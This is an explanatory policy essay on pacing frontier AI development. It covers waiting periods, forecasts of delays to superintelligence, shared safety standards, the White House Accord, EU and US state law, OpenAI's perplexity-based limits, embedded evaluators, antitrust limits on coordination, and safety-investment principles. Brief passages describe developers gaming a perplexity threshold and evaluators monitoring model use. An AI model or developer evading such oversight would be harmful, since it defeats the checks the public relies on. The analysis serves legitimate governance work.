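On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Constantin, Anthropic will use the time to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. No incident caused the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its capability teams to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers.

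Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may extend it. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. The difference between the two periods gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too.

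These measures would delay AI by less time than their length suggests, or in some cases by more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. All of these estimates depend on developers continuing to observe the waiting period as AI takes over its own development.

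| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays add up because they apply to every new generation of models. But during each delay a developer continues its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so it doesn't lose the full 14 or 60 days each time. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

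According to these estimates, the six-week delay to pretraining has an even smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay to pretraining can hold back Anthropic's next product by six weeks while its researchers continue to find better methods, which they can use as soon as training starts. Anthropic would then lose sales and prestige without slowing the underlying research much. Moving more than 100 people out of capability work may well slow that research more, and Lifland's estimate for the delay does not include the effect of this move.

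Some critics find Amodei's plan far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the plan to slowing down to 85. He assumes six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all capability research stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would delay progress by only 84 days. Lifland is less critical, and thinks Anthropic will at least learn how to run a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary.

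Any financial cost to Anthropic from delaying its next model is hard to see so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution or thought the delay too short to matter. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had also spread over the weekend, so we can't attribute the rise to the delay.

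Anthropic's rivals continued to release models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released nine days earlier, in first place and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in second. Anthropic therefore had the top-ranked public model when it announced its six-week delay, which is when a delay would hurt it least. If it loses customers or its ranking, that probably won't happen until 2027, when rivals release models that the delayed one would have competed with. On December 5, five days after the announcement, it was also too early to tell whether rivals would follow.

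Lifland would rather have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This strategy starts with unilateral restraint and becomes conditional later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a small lead can risk starting this way because it can go back to racing if its rival doesn't respond. In practice, the risk is greater if the leader misjudges its lead or if its rival only pretends to slow down.

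Anthropic's rivals have a similar problem, because they cannot see whether it keeps to its 14 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with exceptions for emergencies. The hash would establish when the wait began, but the auditor would also need to see which models the developer's researchers were using during the wait.

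## The missing shared standard for safety

A conditional commitment works only if developers can tell whether their rivals have met the condition. For that they need a shared standard, which has five parts:

1. A measure of capability that puts every developer's models on the same scale.
2. A threshold, or the level of capability at which a developer has to do more.
3. A test of whether the safeguards on a model above the threshold are good enough.
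4. Someone independent of the developer to verify the results.
5. A consequence for a developer that fails.

Nuclear inspection has all five parts of a complete standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures plutonium in kilograms and treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. It checks whether a country's records, seals and cameras would reveal a diversion in time, sends its own inspectors, and can report a country to the UN Security Council. Even a complete standard can fail, as it did when North Korea expelled the inspectors and built a bomb.

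### One danger, three thresholds

Developers first wrote their own safety standards. The table compares how the 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind address AI help with biological weapons, because all three companies treat it as a serious danger. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has said it will do the same.

| Developer | A model crosses the threshold if it | Who judges the safeguards |
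|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| OpenAI | gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | helps people with low to medium resources in set scenarios, adding expected harm on a severe scale | An internal governance body that reviews a safety case |

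The thresholds are worded similarly, but the same model could cross one and not another. In an invented example, a novice had a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, has a 3 percent chance with today's free AI models, and would have a 4 percent chance with a new one. The new model quadruples the chance relative to OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021, but a developer that compared it with today's tools would find an increase of only a third. Google's threshold refers to expected harm, which also depends on how many people might try to make a weapon, so a model with a huge number of users could cross it even if it helped each of them only a little.

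In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added safeguards to a model without knowing whether it had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google followed in August, when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level that Google sets below its threshold. The companies acted in much the same way without a shared standard, at least while precautions were not too burdensome. But each ran its own tests, so nobody could tell which of the three models was the most dangerous.

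The frameworks are vaguer about safeguards. None of the 2025 versions gives a failure rate that would be low enough, so they provide no way to decide whether the 2.9 percent chance per attempt that Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2 Astra is acceptable. A standard could, for example, allow an attacker at most a 10 percent chance of success in 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each could have at most about a 0.1 percent chance of success, and Astra's rate would be almost 28 times too high. A developer that quickly bans suspicious accounts could reasonably argue for a looser limit, because its attackers would get fewer attempts.

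### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, deals mainly with verification. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

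The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish.

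The companies have agreed to hire auditors before agreeing on what the auditors should measure. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but can't judge whether those controls are good enough without a common threshold or test. Each company also chooses its own auditor. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which may fill some of these gaps.

No law makes the companies keep these promises. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms the same way. Still, breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before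 making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A cautious lawyer would make the commitments vaguer and therefore less useful as a standard.

The federal government also reviews some models before release. According to the accounting firm EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements on May 5, 2026, with several developers for early access to their models. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models." PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a return to earlier policy, since Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day in office.

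But a review can't serve as a shared standard if its terms are secret. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the president to release the framework behind the order. A week later, ARI (2026) and allied groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding standards written by the government instead of by companies.

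### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 do bind developers. The table compares them with the Accord.

| Part of a standard | White House Accord | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | None | Mainly the computing power used in training | The computing power used in training |
| Threshold | None; it covers the six companies that signed | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
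| Test of safeguards | Each company's own controls | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who verifies | An auditor the company hires | The European Commission's AI Office | The state can investigate, but no audit is compulsory |
| Consequence | None in law | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sales | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

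Europe's rules, set out in the EU AI Act, come closest to a full standard. A voluntary code of practice adds detail on how to judge safeguards. Developers that sign it must decide in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and in many cases must bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act. But developers still set their own levels of acceptable risk, subject to review by the AI Office, so two companies could both comply while using quite different safeguards. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and how far it covers models that developers use only internally is unclear.

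One advantage of computing power as a measure is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount, so a fixed number of operations corresponds to more capability every year. The Commission can change its threshold in response.

Europe's large fines may still be too small to deter developers from skipping safety tests. The maximum of 3% of yearly turnover is about 11 days' revenue. For the hypothetical developer in the first section, which has Anthropic's revenue, each month of extra testing cost a tenth of a month's revenue, so the maximum fine would equal the cost of less than four months of testing. If the developer thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine, it would gain by skipping any tests that took more than about two months. Europe's power to keep a model off its market is a much greater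 threat. California's maximum fine is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, though a company would also have to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither state sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The Accord, the EU and the two states also do not limit how fast capabilities may grow. In Gan's model, audits without such a limit leave the race unchanged.

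### OpenAI's two principles

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits can change over time, but moving past each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

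OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

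Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually follow probabilities of 50, 80 and 20 percent. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 3, or 0.84, and its perplexity is 2.3. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.3 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives the same tokens 60, 90 and 30 percent has lower scores, with a log-perplexity of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.8.

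In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that training a model to predict a very large body of text produces most of its intelligence, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. He published OpenAI's own scores, which overfeed.news summarises in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns of the table follow from the formula if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

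| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% |

These differences look small but add up over a long text. A model with a score of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage more than three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

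Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considers perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A colleague of hers thinks it is a much better guide than computing power, because so much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. However, Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this can make a decisive race more dangerous.

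But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures what a model learns in pretraining, and reasoning step by step before answering does not improve the score. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed it. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so the measure might work better now, but nobody knows for how long. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text its models had not already seen.

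Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 800. If one developer's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, the models score 0.80 and 0.89 per token. Dividing by the number of letters instead would solve this problem. All developers would still have to use the same text, and an outsider would have to keep it secret, because a model that has seen the text in training will predict it too well.

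A more basic difficulty is that the score does not indicate danger. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, goes further and doubts that intelligence comes in amounts at all. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". A regulator would not need to know what intelligence is if a certain score reliably came before a certain danger, but so far OpenAI's figures link scores to dangerous abilities only after the fact.

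OpenAI's proposal therefore offers a partial measure and an idea for a threshold. Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way to avoid having any limits. That seems too harsh, because requiring proof of safeguards before each step would be a real constraint if someone other than the developer judged the proof. But Downes is right if developers decide for themselves when the limits may change.

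### Amodei's five elements and embedded evaluators

While OpenAI begins with a measure, Amodei begins with what a law should require. In his November essay, he proposes that federal legislation have at least five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they sell, as some state laws already require in part.
- Their models would undergo testing and auditing.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
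- A speed limit, which could include the waiting period that Anthropic is trying out, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Governments and industry would pace the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit and the pacing address the problem that the Accord and existing laws leave out. But a speed limit requires a way to measure how much models' capabilities have advanced. Anthropic prefers tests of particular capabilities to perplexity, and Don't Worry About the Vase complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete alternative. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because an inspector only has to count days, but someone still has to decide which models are advanced enough to require the wait.

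Embedded evaluators could help with verification in ways that ordinary audits can't. When an auditor tests a finished model shortly before release, the developer has already had months to use it. An evaluator with an employee's access could see unreleased models, check how the company divides its computing power, and notice if researchers used a new model during a waiting period. They could also check whether the developer had trained its model to do well on one particular test. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

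An evaluator who has access but no authority may only be able to report a problem to managers who already know about it. It would help if evaluators could publish conclusions without the company's consent, report urgent dangers to a government, and keep their access for a fixed term. But these powers would give developers a reason to keep sensitive discussions away from evaluators, as companies do with opposing lawyers. A law would probably have to make it an offence to conceal information from evaluators.

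### Three bills and an international body

Congress has three serious proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that they share a structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. That would provide a verifier and a consequence, the two parts that voluntary proposals find hardest to supply. The bills differ on the rest:

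- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, developers would face audits, incident reports and risk assessments that depended on their size.
- The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.
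- The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act covers the most parts of a standard and goes furthest on speed. Its evaluators would answer to the government, which removes Karpf's worry about who pays them. But eighteen months is a long time in this field, and as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's main scenario. A licence to release a model under the MONITOR Act does not by itself restrict how a developer uses the model in its own research before release.

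None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change from July, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state laws on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on the dangers of the most advanced models. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, by contrast, would have overridden state laws on those dangers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might have made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

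Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), which should improve the bills' chances. The president could still veto whatever they pass.

An American regulator could not inspect a Chinese developer's laboratories. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a standards and inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. Many countries would decide how to use AI through a kind of "technical UN" above these two bodies.

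The IAEA is a useful example for verification but a poor one for measurement. Plutonium is hard to make and easy to detect, and a kilogram of it is the same everywhere. By contrast, anyone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them at once, and two models with the same perplexity may be dangerous in different ways. Large training data centres are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because inspectors can find them and count the chips. Political support is also thin. In 2026, negotiators for all 20 members of the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding text that advises countries not to create new AI regulators.

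### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Developers could agree among themselves to limit how fast they advance AI, without waiting for a law, but that might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output without asking whether it had good effects. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses. An agreement not to train more capable models for six months looks a lot like a limit on output.

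Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members for fear that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and AI developers would have to argue something very similar. Courts also have reason to be suspicious of joint delays. In 1969, the government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

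The president's approval doesn't protect a company either. In 1940, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval from government officials gave no immunity to oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high. Developers that used the Accord's regular meetings to agree on a slower pace would therefore run a real legal risk. Agreeing on how to test safeguards should be much safer, because courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against their harm to competition, and a common test doesn't have to stop anyone from building a better model.

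Developers have several ways around the problem:

- A developer can slow down alone, as Anthropic has done. If others independently follow, they have not made an agreement.
- Developers can jointly ask for a law that sets the pace, because the courts protect petitions to the government even from competitors acting together.
- The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. Its letter does not stop customers from suing, and it has no force in Europe.
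- Congress can grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act, for example, gave medical suppliers a defence when they coordinated during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- An independent body can set the threshold and the test, and each developer can then decide for itself how to respond.

It is unclear whether conditional commitments are legal under antitrust law. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, after its chief executive explained on a call with investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A developer that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do should therefore tie the offer to safety tests rather than to prices or launch dates. Evaluators who work at several developers should be similarly careful,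 because passing one company's launch plans to another could make them the hub of an illegal agreement.

A law that sets the limit is the most secure solution. It protects developers from claims that they conspired and binds those that would have refused to join. An antitrust exemption would be quicker to write, but it would leave each company free to withdraw and lend some support to Sacks's accusation that the companies want a cartel.

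### The case against one standard

Developers have an incentive to game any single measure. A limit on perplexity gives them a reason to make a model look worse than it is. If a developer altered its model's output so that every correct token got 10 percent less probability, its log-perplexity would rise from 0.76 to about 0.87, although it would be just as capable. An evaluator with access to the weights would probably catch such a crude trick. A developer could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the computing power it saves to teach the model to reason. This would be harder to object to because it obeys the rule, but the model would still be more dangerous. Using several measures at once, including tests of particular dangers, would make gaming harder but would complicate the standard.

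A standard can also protect established companies from new ones. In the 1980s, when a private standards body was considering whether to approve plastic electrical conduit, makers of steel conduit in the United States recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court later held that the steel conduit makers could be liable under antitrust law. Large AI developers would presumably have the most experts to send to a standards body, which could also lead to regulatory capture. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 give smaller developers lighter duties, which helps with cost but doesn't help a new competitor whose approach to safety doesn't fit the incumbents' test.

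Writing a specific safety test into law is risky while the science is immature. The three developers that added biological safeguards in 2025 could not tell whether their models had crossed their own thresholds, so a law that copied one of their tests would have given that test more authority than it deserved. Lawmakers could instead specify the danger and let a regulator update the test, as Europe does with its computing threshold.

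A common safety test can be safer than several different ones, although critics might object that developers who share a test also share its blind spots. Suppose three developers' models have the same dangerous flaw, and any test has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If all three developers use the same test, there is a 20 percent chance that it misses the flaw in all three models. If they use three independent tests, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 49 percent. If one flawed release is enough to cause a disaster, separate tests are worse, unless a developer that finds the flaw tells the others. A sensible standard would set a common minimum, encourage further tests and require developers to share what they find.

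The hardest problem is developers outside the standard. Only six companies signed the Accord, none of them European or Chinese. Europe's Act reaches further because it applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But a developer that doesn't need European customers can ignore it, and once someone has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall them. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips. Such controls may slow an outsider down without making its models safer.

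Developers outside a shared safety standard matter more the closer they are to catching up, because those following it can't delay by more than their lead without being overtaken. If that lead shrinks, the leading developers may have to drop a limit they could keep to a year earlier, even if their own models have become more dangerous.

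## Principles proposed for how developers should invest in safety

A law can set minimum safeguards, but each developer must still decide how to use its money, staff and computing power. Philosophers, computer scientists and developers have proposed principles for that decision since at least 2002. Different principles address how much to invest in safety, what to invest in, and with whom to share the work and its results.

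Four tests help to compare them:

1. Does the principle weaken the incentive to race?
2. Can outsiders check whether a developer follows it?
3. Does it still help if one developer refuses to follow it?
4. Could it speed up AI capabilities?

### A minimum share

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed the best-known figure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. At the time, an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. If the 6 percent of computing power Anthropic uses for safety is a fair guide to its research budget, it would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach one-third.

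Others have suggested a quarter. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, chose that figure because safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of a nuclear plant. Neither figure is based on an estimate of how much research it would take to make AI safe.

The effect of a minimum share also depends on what counts as safety. The research that Bengio and colleagues want funded includes making models more honest and more reliable in new situations. Customers already pay for both, so a developer could meet much of the target with work it would have done anyway.

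The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that developers eventually use at least 25 percent of their computing power for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors would only need to check that the work had been published, not judge whether it was really about safety. A developer that used this computing power for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The requirement would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if developers used all of it for capabilities, and rise once the system worked.

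Outsiders could check the shares from records. Larsen and Dean want each developer to log every job its chips run, sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an auditor to verify. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That error matters more when the limit is tight. If 6 units of capability research went unnoticed, a developer with an allowance of 20 units would exceed it by less than a third, but one with an allowance of 5 would do more than twice the research it was allowed.

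A minimum safety share does little to weaken the incentive to race, because the first developer to build very advanced AI still gets the same prize. That is why a 25 percent safety share left more than half of the danger in Gan's simulated race. But Gan finds that a single developer loses little by committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

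### Effort that rises with danger

A fixed share requires the same effort for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues therefore also propose "if-then" commitments, in which a developer states in advance what precautions it will take if its models show particular dangerous abilities. Legal requirements would tighten automatically as AI reached set milestones, and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They could then increase capability only once they had evidence of safety, as under the rules OpenAI and Amodei proposed in November 2026.

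ptd would require the 25 percent share once a model scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and a larger share after that. ptd assumes that danger doubles every 5 points, so a model at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169. If the worst AI-enabled attack so far did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage, as ptd estimates, an attack 150 times as bad would cost roughly as much as the Chernobyl disaster. ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The requirement would also take effect late, since AI would outperform top human experts at nearly everything at a score of around 210, according to the AI Futures Project's model.

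The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would set the threshold by activity. If a particular way of automating AI research looked likely to cause severe harm, policy would encourage developers to move computing power and staff out of it. They could use these resources to spread existing AI more widely, make models safer, or help society withstand the effects.

The most direct principle is to limit risk itself. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors estimate the chance that a developer causes an existential catastrophe, and suggests a limit of roughly 1 percent per month for each of three developers. American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The proposed limit for each developer is about 14,000 times as high per hour, even though an existential catastrophe would be much worse than a plane crash.

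A monthly limit on risk doesn't limit the total unless something also limits the number of months. Three developers that each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month would together reach a 40 percent chance of one after 17 months and 84 percent after five years. A developer that stayed just under the limit for years could therefore be more dangerous than one that exceeded it briefly.

Still, a risk limit weakens the incentive to race more than a minimum share does, because under a limit a developer can advance faster only by becoming safer. The AI Futures Project expects that developers might even coordinate on safer methods that need ten times as much computing power. Compliance would be hard to check, however. Developers would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A developer not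 subject to the limit could also overtake those that are.

### Differential development and defence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in 2002. The principle, as stated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. He was responding to the argument that people will eventually build anything they can. Even if that is true, people can still influence which technologies come first, and the order matters because, for example, a vaccine is more useful before a pandemic than after it.

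Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the principle in 2022 and described three kinds of technology that deserve priority. The first makes a dangerous technology safer, as alignment methods do for AI. The second defends against it, as better software security does against AI hackers. The third replaces it with something less dangerous, such as a narrow AI system that predicts protein structures but can't plan or act by itself.

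Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related philosophy called "d/acc" in 2023. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up work on technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and air filtration against disease, without giving one company or government control over everyone else.

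Defence has an advantage over most other ways of investing in safety, because it still helps if a rival refuses to take part. A patched computer is harder to break into, no matter which developer's model is used to attack it. But Bengio and colleagues expect capable enough AI to get past defences that people build. Defences built by AI might work better, but only if developers first learn to make that AI safe. Defence therefore gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but does not replace that work.

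Using AI for defensive work can also speed up capabilities. A model that can find a flaw for a defender can find it for an attacker, as Mythos showed, so a developer can present almost any improvement in hacking ability as defensive. Outsiders can check whether a vaccine works or a company has fixed its software, but they can't easily check whether the developer needed its most powerful model for that work.

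Some advocates ask developers to devote a large part of their AI labour (the work their models can do) to defence. This commitment would be modest at first and grow as AI took over more of the research. EconoTimes reports that in one week of July, research done by AI used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing power, while safety used 6 percent. Half of that AI labour would therefore have used about as much computing power as all of the company's safety work.

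A developer that kept such a promise for long could fall behind, because AI labour also produces better AI. In a hypothetical example, a reckless developer puts all its AI labour into capability research and doubles its research capacity every six months, while a careful one puts in half and doubles its capacity every year. The careful developer stays ahead for two years if it starts with four times the reckless developer's capacity, but for only one year if it starts with twice as much. The principle is therefore safer to follow when the decisive period is short and the careful developer starts it well ahead.

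### Work that no customer pays for

Another way to choose safety projects is to leave out those the market will fund anyway. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $30 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of three developers. None of them would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $30 million after costs, and the public would benefit too. By contrast, a developer that stops its agent from deleting a customer's files earns back much of the cost through sales.

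As an example of work with broad benefits, Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that he wants defences that work against any new pathogen, because AI may make it easier to create one. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of the company, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the company's original plans, the foundation did not say when it would spend the money.

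Research with little commercial value is also less likely to speed up capabilities, since a method that makes models more useful usually has commercial value. But outsiders would struggle to check whether a developer is following this principle. They would need to know what the developer would have done without it, and a developer can describe nearly any project as one the market would have neglected.

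### Publishing and working together

In its charter, OpenAI promised to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". Public goods, such as published research, are things one person can use without leaving less for others. OpenAI expected to publish less of its ordinary research because of safety and security concerns, but thought sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

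Publishing safety results passes the second and third tests well, because anyone can see whether a paper exists, and a rival that publishes nothing can still use the paper to make its own models safer. But publishing them does little to weaken the incentive to race, because a developer that shares only its safety work keeps its lead in capability. Publishing all research, including capability research, would end the race in Gan's model.

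It is hard to share safety research without revealing capabilities research, because a study of how to monitor a new model may show how the developer built it. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer required to publish all its safety code might stop testing safety methods on its real products, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore let developers withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, if an auditor with full access agreed.

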